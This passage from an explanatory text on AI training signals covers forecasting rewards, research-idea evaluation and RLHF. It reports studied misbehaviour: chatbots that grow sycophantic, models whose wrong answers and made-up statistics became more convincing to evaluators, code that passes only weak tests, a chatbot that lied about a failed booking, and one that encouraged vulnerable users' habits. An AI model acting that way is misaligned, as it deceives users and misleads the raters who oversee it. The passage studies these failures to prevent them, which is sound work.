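An unpublished election forecast can't affect the vote, and the result becomes known whatever the forecast was. Questions about elections, interest rates or court cases therefore avoid two problems with police and hospital records, where some outcomes are missing because of someone's decision and others were changed by the prediction itself. But a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and when it does, a forecaster who correctly said 20% looks worse than one who said 90%.

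### Rewarding a model when events resolve

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model called Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. The training works like this:

1. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at some date and generate a question about an event that should be settled later.
2. The model sees only information from before that date, reasons about it and gives a probability. It does this four times.
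3. A separate language model reads later news and determines whether the event happened.
4. Each of the four forecasts receives a score, and training makes the reasoning behind the above-average ones more likely.

The model that checks the result is never given the forecasts, so a persuasive argument in a forecast can't affect its judgment. It may still get a result wrong, which adds noise.

The researchers tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Taking the median of seven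 forecasts from the untrained model gave 0.239, so most of the gain did not come from averaging out random variation in its answers.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The reward in this training was the log score:

reward = y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance. The table shows what a model would earn for three forecasts.

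| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

When the evidence supports a 70% chance, a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than a forecast of 70% if the event happens, but the heavy penalty in the other 30% of cases outweighs the gain. If p is the forecast and q is the chance that the evidence supports, the average reward is q·ln(p) + (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, so the honest forecast has the highest average reward.

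Statisticians call a rule with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score is another. Some natural-looking rules lack the property, such as rewarding the model with the probability it gave to whatever happened. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% would earn 0.70, so training on that reward would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

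### One lucky result and many results

A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score only on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a die will land on six. The right forecast is 1/6, but if the die lands on six, a forecast of 100% scores highest.

Scoring a model on more results soon corrects for the luck in any single one. If one model puts the chance of rolling a six with a fair die at 1/6 and another always puts it at 50%, the second gets the better Brier score on any single roll that lands on six. Over 60 rolls, it gets the better score only if more than 20 are sixes, which happens in about one of every 2,200 sets of 60 rolls.

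Real events are much less alike than rolls of a die, so a model needs many of them to learn from. Levy tested the effect of luck with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, he rewarded a small model for getting close to the true answer. In another, he treated the answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for getting close to the result. After 512 problems, models trained on the true answers were right about 75% of the time. Those trained on the random results averaged 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. When Levy trained models on real events that had already resolved, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

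Turtel and colleagues used a much larger model than Levy's mathematics experiment did, and ten times as many questions. Levy had also divided each reward by the spread of rewards among the model's answers to the same question, a step that Turtel and colleagues left out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this common step can push a model away from honest probabilities.

Suppose the right forecast is 20%, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around that figure. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast matters four times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, so the rewards are four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread makes the cases where the event happened count a quarter as much as they should. The model then learns as if the chance were

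(0.20/4) / (0.20/4 + 0.80) = 6%

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, this step made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often its top prediction came true. A developer who checked only the top predictions would have missed the problem. In a note from October 2026, Levy says he regrets using the step and that it weakens his findings about training on outcomes.

### Learning from the crowd's forecast

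Levy had more success with a different target, prediction market prices. On a market such as Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 60%. He rewarded small models for matching the current prices of 512 heavily traded questions. The models learned quickly and came closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from 2024.

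A market price is a pooled human judgment (D in the symbols used earlier), so this is a model of the judge. Levy's test shows that his models learned to agree with the market, which isn't the same as predicting events better.

Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of such systems, describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a trade of variance for bias. Suppose a certain type of event has a 70% chance and the market always says 60%. A model trained on prices will be wrong by 10 percentage points however much data it gets. A model trained on the results of n such events will learn an average that typically misses by √(0.7 × 0.3/n). That is about 14 points with 10 events and 5 points with 100. The break-even point is

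n = (0.7 × 0.3)/0.1² = 21 events

If the market were wrong by only 2 points, a developer would need 525 events before the results became the better teacher.

Market prices are often a good training signal when the market is confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that the market gave one outcome a probability of at least 80% on 45% of the questions, and was right on about 95% of these. Training on outcomes may help more where the market is undecided. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the results of more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and let it search for its own evidence. Its overall score was almost the same as that of Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256), at about a twentieth of the running cost. Its lead over the larger models was widest on questions where the market was undecided.

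### Models against human forecasters

The best forecasting bots now do about as well as professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares teams of ten professionals from Metaculus and the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot.

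A second comparison gave a similar result. De Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark. He works with a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

These contests show that language models can forecast well, but not how much of that skill came from training on outcomes, because the complete systems they rank also differ in their underlying models and search tools.

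### Leaked answers, long waits and missing questions

Training on past events works only if the model can't recall or look up the answer. A language model may have read about an event in its original training data, so Turtel and colleagues used only events that resolved after those data ended. They also dropped news articles without a clear publication date. A model that searches the web could find the answer there, so Afifi and colleagues filtered web pages, search results and financial data by date. When the target is a market price, the developer also has to hide the price. Levy found the exact price, or a figure close to it, in 8 of his 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain his results.

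These precautions limit how far ahead a model can practise forecasting. If its original training data end in January and the developer trains it on forecasts in December, the usable questions can span at most 11 months. Turtel and colleagues' questions took between a few days and several weeks to resolve, so their results are weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

Ye and colleagues ask for a new forecast on several dates before each event resolves, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. Their best model's Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the errors for every possible outcome. Training on several dates worked better than training on one. But all the forecasts about an event share its result, so four forecasts of one election average out luck much less well than forecasts of four elections.

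Resolved questions can also differ from unresolved ones. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen by the end of the year, and 40 of these events will happen, spread evenly over the months. By the end of June, 20 questions have resolved, all to yes, because a question can't resolve to no before its deadline. A model trained on the resolved questions would learn that such events always happen. The developer can avoid this error by using only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.

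Other gaps are harder to close. Turtel and colleagues discarded events whose results their checking model couldn't confidently determine, and Levy chose the most heavily traded markets. As a result, neither dataset contains many obscure or ambiguous events, which may be the ones users most want help with.

### Forecasts that influence events

Scoring a model on questions about past events creates no incentive to influence those events, because they have already happened. A developer can create that incentive by publishing the model's forecasts and then training it on the outcomes.

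Suppose a well-known model's published forecast gives a probability p that a bank will fail within a month. Some customers who read it withdraw their money, so the actual chance of failure becomes 20% + 0.7p.

| Announced chance | Actual chance of failure | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

Of the three forecasts, only the middle one is accurate after customers have reacted to it, yet it gets the worst score. The model scores best by announcing that the bank will certainly fail, because the announcement makes the outcome much easier to predict. This training would reward the model for causing bank runs, even if nobody intended that and the model didn't start with that aim.

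Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*. They call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after publication, as 66.7% does in the example. They show that proper scoring rules generally do not reward fixed points when forecasts affect events. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, one can design a rule whose best forecasts come as close to a fixed point as desired. They prove this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes.

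Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, change when the model gets a score instead. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but a random process decides whether anyone reads the answer. If people read it, the model receives no reward. If the system hides it, the model receives a score once the result is known. The average reward is then

P(hidden) × E[score of p | hidden]

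The forecast p can't influence the event when nobody reads it, so the model does best by predicting what will happen if p goes unread. If the bank would have a 30% chance of failing without any announcement, the best answer is 30%, and the model gains nothing by frightening customers.

If the system hides one answer in 100, the developer must ask 10,000 questions to get 100 results for training, and people sometimes don't get an answer they wanted. The answer also predicts what would happen if nobody read it. If customers read the forecast of 30%, the formula above gives the bank a 41% chance of failing. A counterfactual oracle is therefore most useful for events its readers can't affect, or for people who want to know what will happen if they do nothing. It also works less well if another published forecast can influence the event when this one stays hidden.

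### Research ideas before and after the work

Choosing a research project also involves a forecast, because reviewers decide which proposals deserve time and money before anyone has done the work. A model could learn to judge proposals from reviewers' ratings or from how past projects turned out.

Ratings of research ideas can change once someone tries them. In an earlier study, reviewers had judged ideas from a language model to be more novel than those of human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, with more than 100 hours of work on each. Reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and on many measures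 the human ideas now scored higher.

The study avoids the problem of selective labels because the researchers received their ideas at random. Its final ratings are still judgments, but like the hiring team's vote, they come from people who had seen much more than the first reviewers. Training a model on the original ratings would have taught it to favour ideas that sound good on paper.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) use a firmer outcome in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a language model on about 6,000 of these pairs and combined it with a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of new pairs. On a set of language-processing ideas that experts also judged, the model was right 64.4% of the time, while the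 experts were right 48.9% of the time. Published papers provide thousands of results, but journals and conferences select which papers to publish, so projects that failed completely are mostly missing.

### Learning from programs that have run

For some technical choices, a developer can try every option and record all the results. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for programs that solve machine-learning tasks. An AI agent may write dozens of programs for one task, and running each can take hours. The paper's "World Reward Model" reads two programs and predicts which will score higher, so the agent does not have to run both.

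The researchers trained the model on 5,000 pairs of programs that had already run. Training raised its accuracy on 12,438 other pairs from 54.5% to 79.4%. General-purpose language models were between 53% and 62% accurate. Extra reasoning raised the accuracy of one of them by only 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that these models lacked experience of what works.

Some programs appeared in both the training and the test pairs. On the 501 test pairs where neither program had appeared in training, accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 48.1% before training. All 26 tasks had also appeared in training, so the test provides little evidence of how well the model would do on a new kind of task.

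The model's confidence was also a good guide to its accuracy. On the 38% of pairs where it was most confident, it chose correctly 95.2% of the time. When Lee and colleagues used it to replace most of the test runs inside two research agents, the work took less than a quarter of the time and the final programs scored almost the same. Another selection model, which was right on only 56% of pairs, also saved time but made the final programs worse.

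Even with a complete set of results, researchers must choose which label to train on. Lee and colleagues describe one program that always scores 0.60 and another that scores 0.61 with a 51% chance and otherwise 0. The second program wins more often, so a model trained to pick winners would choose it, even though its average score is 0.31. A model trained on the scores would choose the first program, which makes that model better for someone who needs a reliable program.

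### TASTE: experts as the standard

In some research, no benchmark can show which idea was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. A language model wrote 135 proposals to answer 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Four of the ten researchers in the study rated each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings.

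The researchers' first opinions were close to useless as labels, because another researcher agreed with a preference only 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points between the ratings, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

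The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. When Fable 5 reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

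The models erred partly because they used different criteria from the researchers. The researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Judging from its overall score, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

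The low scores can't show that the models would choose worse research, because nobody has carried out the proposals. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus about four minutes to discuss each one. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. By comparison, *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well people and models design experiments, paid its 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

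Keeping only the judgments that researchers were confident in and agreed on removes noise, as it did for the child-abuse hotline, but it keeps any mistaken belief the researchers share. It also removes the close calls, where a funder most needs advice. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked. A model trained on many more of these labels might do well on the test by learning the tastes of the ten researchers.

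### Research whose success takes years to show

Expert labels remain attractive because carrying out research proposals to see how they turn out takes far more time and money. The ratings and discussions for TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Its proposals were modelled on human-written ones that each allow for one or two people working for four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. At that rate, carrying out the 50 proposals in the final test would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million for computing. Even then, four months' work might not show whether an idea mattered.

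Some projects use the research community's later behaviour instead. *TastyBench* measures how quickly a paper gathers citations, but acknowledges that this is probably a flawed substitute for quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether models can anticipate which problems and methods researchers will pursue next, and warns that a close match doesn't make an idea good. Both labels come from people who are better informed than a proposal's first reviewers, but they also reflect fashion. A good idea that nobody funded would gather no citations and be labelled poor.

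Outcomes work better in the parts of safety research that people can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten measurable safety problems, including deception and flattery, and used public benchmarks to test whether a new training method helped. The agents' strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. This approach doesn't work for dangers that no benchmark covers. Some safety work aims to prevent a failure in systems that don't exist yet, and if it succeeds, there may be no failure to record.

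The discussions in TASTE suggest how to divide the work between training on outcomes and training on expert judgment. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and experiments could settle many of these. Another 21% came from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, and no experiment can determine how much weight importance should get. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading would fix.

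A funder could train a model on the results of small experiments to estimate how likely an idea is to work, and ask experts how valuable success would be. Suppose proposal A has a 60% chance of working and experts value its success at 3 points, while proposal B has a 20% chance and a value of 10 points. A's expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and B's is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, but a model trained only on which projects worked would rank A higher.

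## Chat assistants: raters' approval and later consequences

People who rate a chatbot's answers judge its advice before anyone has acted on it, much as reviewers judge research proposals before the research is done. Many users do act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice about health, careers and relationships.

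Suppose a customer can't make a flight that cost $300 and asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A is to cancel, because the airline will refund the fare. Answer B is that the fare is probably non-refundable, but the flight can be moved to another date for $100. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A, which is better news. But the airline refunds only 10% of tickets like this one, so customers who follow A lose an average of $270 (0.9 × $300), and those who follow B lose $100. In the symbols used earlier, D favours A and Y* favours B.

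### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Turned round, the reward model's formula, P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the difference in score that a 70% preference implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exact result of training a chatbot on such scores with the usual penalty for drifting:

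new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A weaker penalty means a higher β. If the chatbot first gave answer A to 20% of customers and B to the rest, training multiplies the odds of A by (0.70/0.30)^β.

| β | Customers who get answer A |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 5 | 95% |

Three in ten raters preferred B, but after strong training the assistant gives B to only one customer in twenty. A stronger penalty slows the shift away from B but gives the reward model no information about refunds.

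Shapira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of several answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, but an average over all prompts would not show the large minority where training makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

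Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the flight example, deducting 0.85 from answer A's reward would keep that answer at 20%. They prove that this kind of correction changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they did not train a model with it. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement and a developer who already knows which beliefs are false.

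### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Raters who are trying hard to find mistakes can still be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's approval with correctness on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

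The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question. They also hired 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers to 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
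|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of arguments on this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general ratings. The evaluators had not stopped trying, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

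Before training, the question-answering model sometimes argued for one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed its mistakes. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator cited made-up statistics from an answer as a reason for agreeing with it. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

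In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they trained without them. Having noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. This weak automatic check had much the same effect as ratings from hurried people. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

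These models were small by today's standards, and people with more time would have caught more errors. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same pattern in a different setting. RLHF raised the share of a chatbot's answers with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained chatbot also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and "paltering" (true statements that mislead).

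### Rating after the consequences

Developers could let raters see what happened before asking for a rating. Doing this with real purchases or medical decisions would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which works like this:

1. A user who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a list of their features, and the user doesn't.
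2. The user buys one of the products or none.
3. A second model, called the world model, simulates the result. A buyer might learn that the new television lacks 8K.
4. A rater who knows these results compares two such conversations and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

For training, a large language model simulated the user, the rater and the results. Liang and colleagues then measured how well the trained chatbots served their users. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a $1,000 television when the cheapest suitable one was $800 scored 0.8. The table gives results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B.

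| When the rater judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own, smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the benefit to users fell. In one example, this chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

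Liang and colleagues also tested chatbots of both kinds on 200 people, who rated the service twice.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot. The training also had some effect outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the version trained with hindsight 0.50.

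The shopping task suits the method unusually well because one fact is enough to tell whether a purchase was a mistake. But participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so anyone a chatbot had talked out of a suitable television would never have found out. This is another case of the selective labels problem.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can help, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. By contrast, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings can earn higher ones by raising the rater's expectations. The developer can keep the simulation's errors independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of the world model's input. The results with the smaller simulator support the argument, since it was less accurate but still produced a chatbot that helped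 its users.

But a simulation that flattery can't influence may still be wrong. In the flight example, cancelling costs the customer $300 × (1 − q) on average, where q is the chance of a refund. If the simulator sets q at 30% when the truth is 10%, cancelling appears to cost $210, and changing the date for $100 still looks better. If it sets q at 70%, cancelling appears to cost only $90, and training will favour the bad advice to cancel. The ranking reverses when the simulator's q passes two-thirds. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because they would all see the same simulated refunds.

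The shopping simulator only had to report whether a product had a listed feature. For advice about a career or an illness, it would have to predict how someone's life would go, which is the forecast that raters find hard in the first place. It would also need to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two courses of action by at most

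γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards for a single step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the total reward is at most 10. Stopping after 10 steps could distort the comparison by up to 3.1, and stopping after 50 steps by up to 0.05. This guarantee limits the error from stopping the simulation early, but it assumes the simulation is accurate. A developer could check its accuracy by asking a sample of real customers, a month later, whether their refund had arrived.

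### Thumbs-up as a reward

Real users' reactions are plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect. But users usually click "thumbs up" before trying the advice, so most of these reactions are not outcomes, though they look like outcomes because they come after the answer.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a reward that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed their anger. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

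Before the update's release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it also liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than these impressions and released the update.

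The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the mistake on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account, it also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

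The trial was weak evidence because it measured users' clicks, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model. The clicks had also been part of the training reward, so the trial partly tested whether the training had worked as designed. The experts' impressions were vaguer but came from a separate source. Still, this is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

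Experiments show why users' approval can reward bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot set up either to take their side or not. People whose chatbot took their side became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so the study doesn't show how the conflicts ended.

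In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, but approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had already been distorted. That fits the results with hindsight, although the people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

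Even a rating after every conversation can miss effects that develop over weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people who talked to an AI for a month. A version that sought a relationship with them improved their mood during conversations, but this improvement shrank over the month, and their wellbeing showed no lasting benefit.

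### Training that singles out a few users

A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently depending on how they are likely to rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users asked for help with problems such as drug use. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging the habit.

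Even when only 2% of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A simple calculation shows why this can happen even when such users are rare. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice, and the other 2 approve only of encouragement.

- Sound advice for everyone earns 98 thumbs-up.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 2.
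- Sound advice for the 98 and encouragement for the other 2 earns all 100.

Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change in this model. Making general safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence.

They also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but not always. In one task, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip.

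All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how often this would happen with real ones. The model is less likely to target paid raters, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer. It can still learn what persuades raters in general, as Wen and colleagues found with real people.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

The label also depends on the question raters answer. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. The meal rule, for example, covered food with a high sugar content. One group read the rule and decided whether each item broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only reported whether features such as high sugar content were present. The researchers then counted an item as a violation if it had any of those features.

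The factual questions led to more judgments that an item was a violation, although the two methods seem equivalent. Twenty people judged each of 2,000 items by each method. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The gap persisted when the researchers told the second group what the judgments were about, for instance whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome". Of the borderline meals, 63% received significantly different labels under the two methods. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

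Models trained on the factual answers were also harsher, and they predicted people's verdicts less accurately. The drop in accuracy was as large as that from discarding at least half of the training data. For online comments, changing the question improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

Someone rating a chatbot might have to say whether an answer is correct, whether they like it, or whether a user should follow it. Raters could like the flight advice in answer A but think a user shouldn't follow it. Asking whether a user should follow the advice prompts raters to think about whether it would work, although it doesn't teach them about airline refunds.

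### Principles, rubrics and AI raters

Developers no longer rely on a single approval score. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI describes rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written principles and whether users like the answer. Developers must judge how much each one counts, and the episode shows what can happen when that balance changes. Sharma and colleagues write that in 2026 developers also generate training examples from written specifications or "constitutions", but that human feedback still plays a central part.

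An AI rater can apply such principles to far more answers than people could read. In Constitutional AI, a language model gives the feedback that trains the reward model. Liang and colleagues cite research in which AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback. Fatigue doesn't make AI raters inconsistent, but like human raters, they can judge answers before the results are known. In the shopping experiments, the immediate ratings came from a language model, which rewarded false claims about televisions because it had no more information about the result than a human customer would have had.

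An expert's knowledge of consequences can enter the reward through a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to a particular question should cover. The expert writes the list and sets the weights, and an AI rater checks each answer against it:

reward = (sum of points for the criteria that the answer meets)/(sum of all positive points)

A travel agent who knows how rarely the airline pays refunds might write this rubric for the flight question:

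| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the fare may be non-refundable | 5 | No | Yes |
| Offers a way to keep most of the ticket's value | 3 | No | Yes |
| Recommends or offers a specific action | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises a refund without checking the fare | −6 | Yes | No |

Answer A earns (2 − 6)/10 = −0.4 and answer B earns 10/10 = 1. The agent can write the list before seeing any answers, so no answer can influence the criteria. The AI rater can still make mistakes, and the list will be incomplete. An answer that buries the warning in its last line would earn the same 5 points as one that opens with it, and training will reinforce answers that exploit such gaps if the gaps make a high reward easier to reach.

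A rubric also turns answers to a series of factual questions into a verdict, the step that failed in Balagopalan and colleagues' study. They had ordinary online workers judge photographs and short comments, so the gap between a rubric's verdict and a direct one may differ when experts judge advice. A developer can measure that gap by asking experts for an overall verdict on a sample of answers and comparing those verdicts with the rubric's totals. Each answer would need several experts, since their ratings are noisy. Where the verdicts and totals disagree, the developer can check what happened to customers who took the advice to help decide whether to change the rubric or distrust the experts' verdict.

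## Reasoning and agents: rewarding results or approving steps

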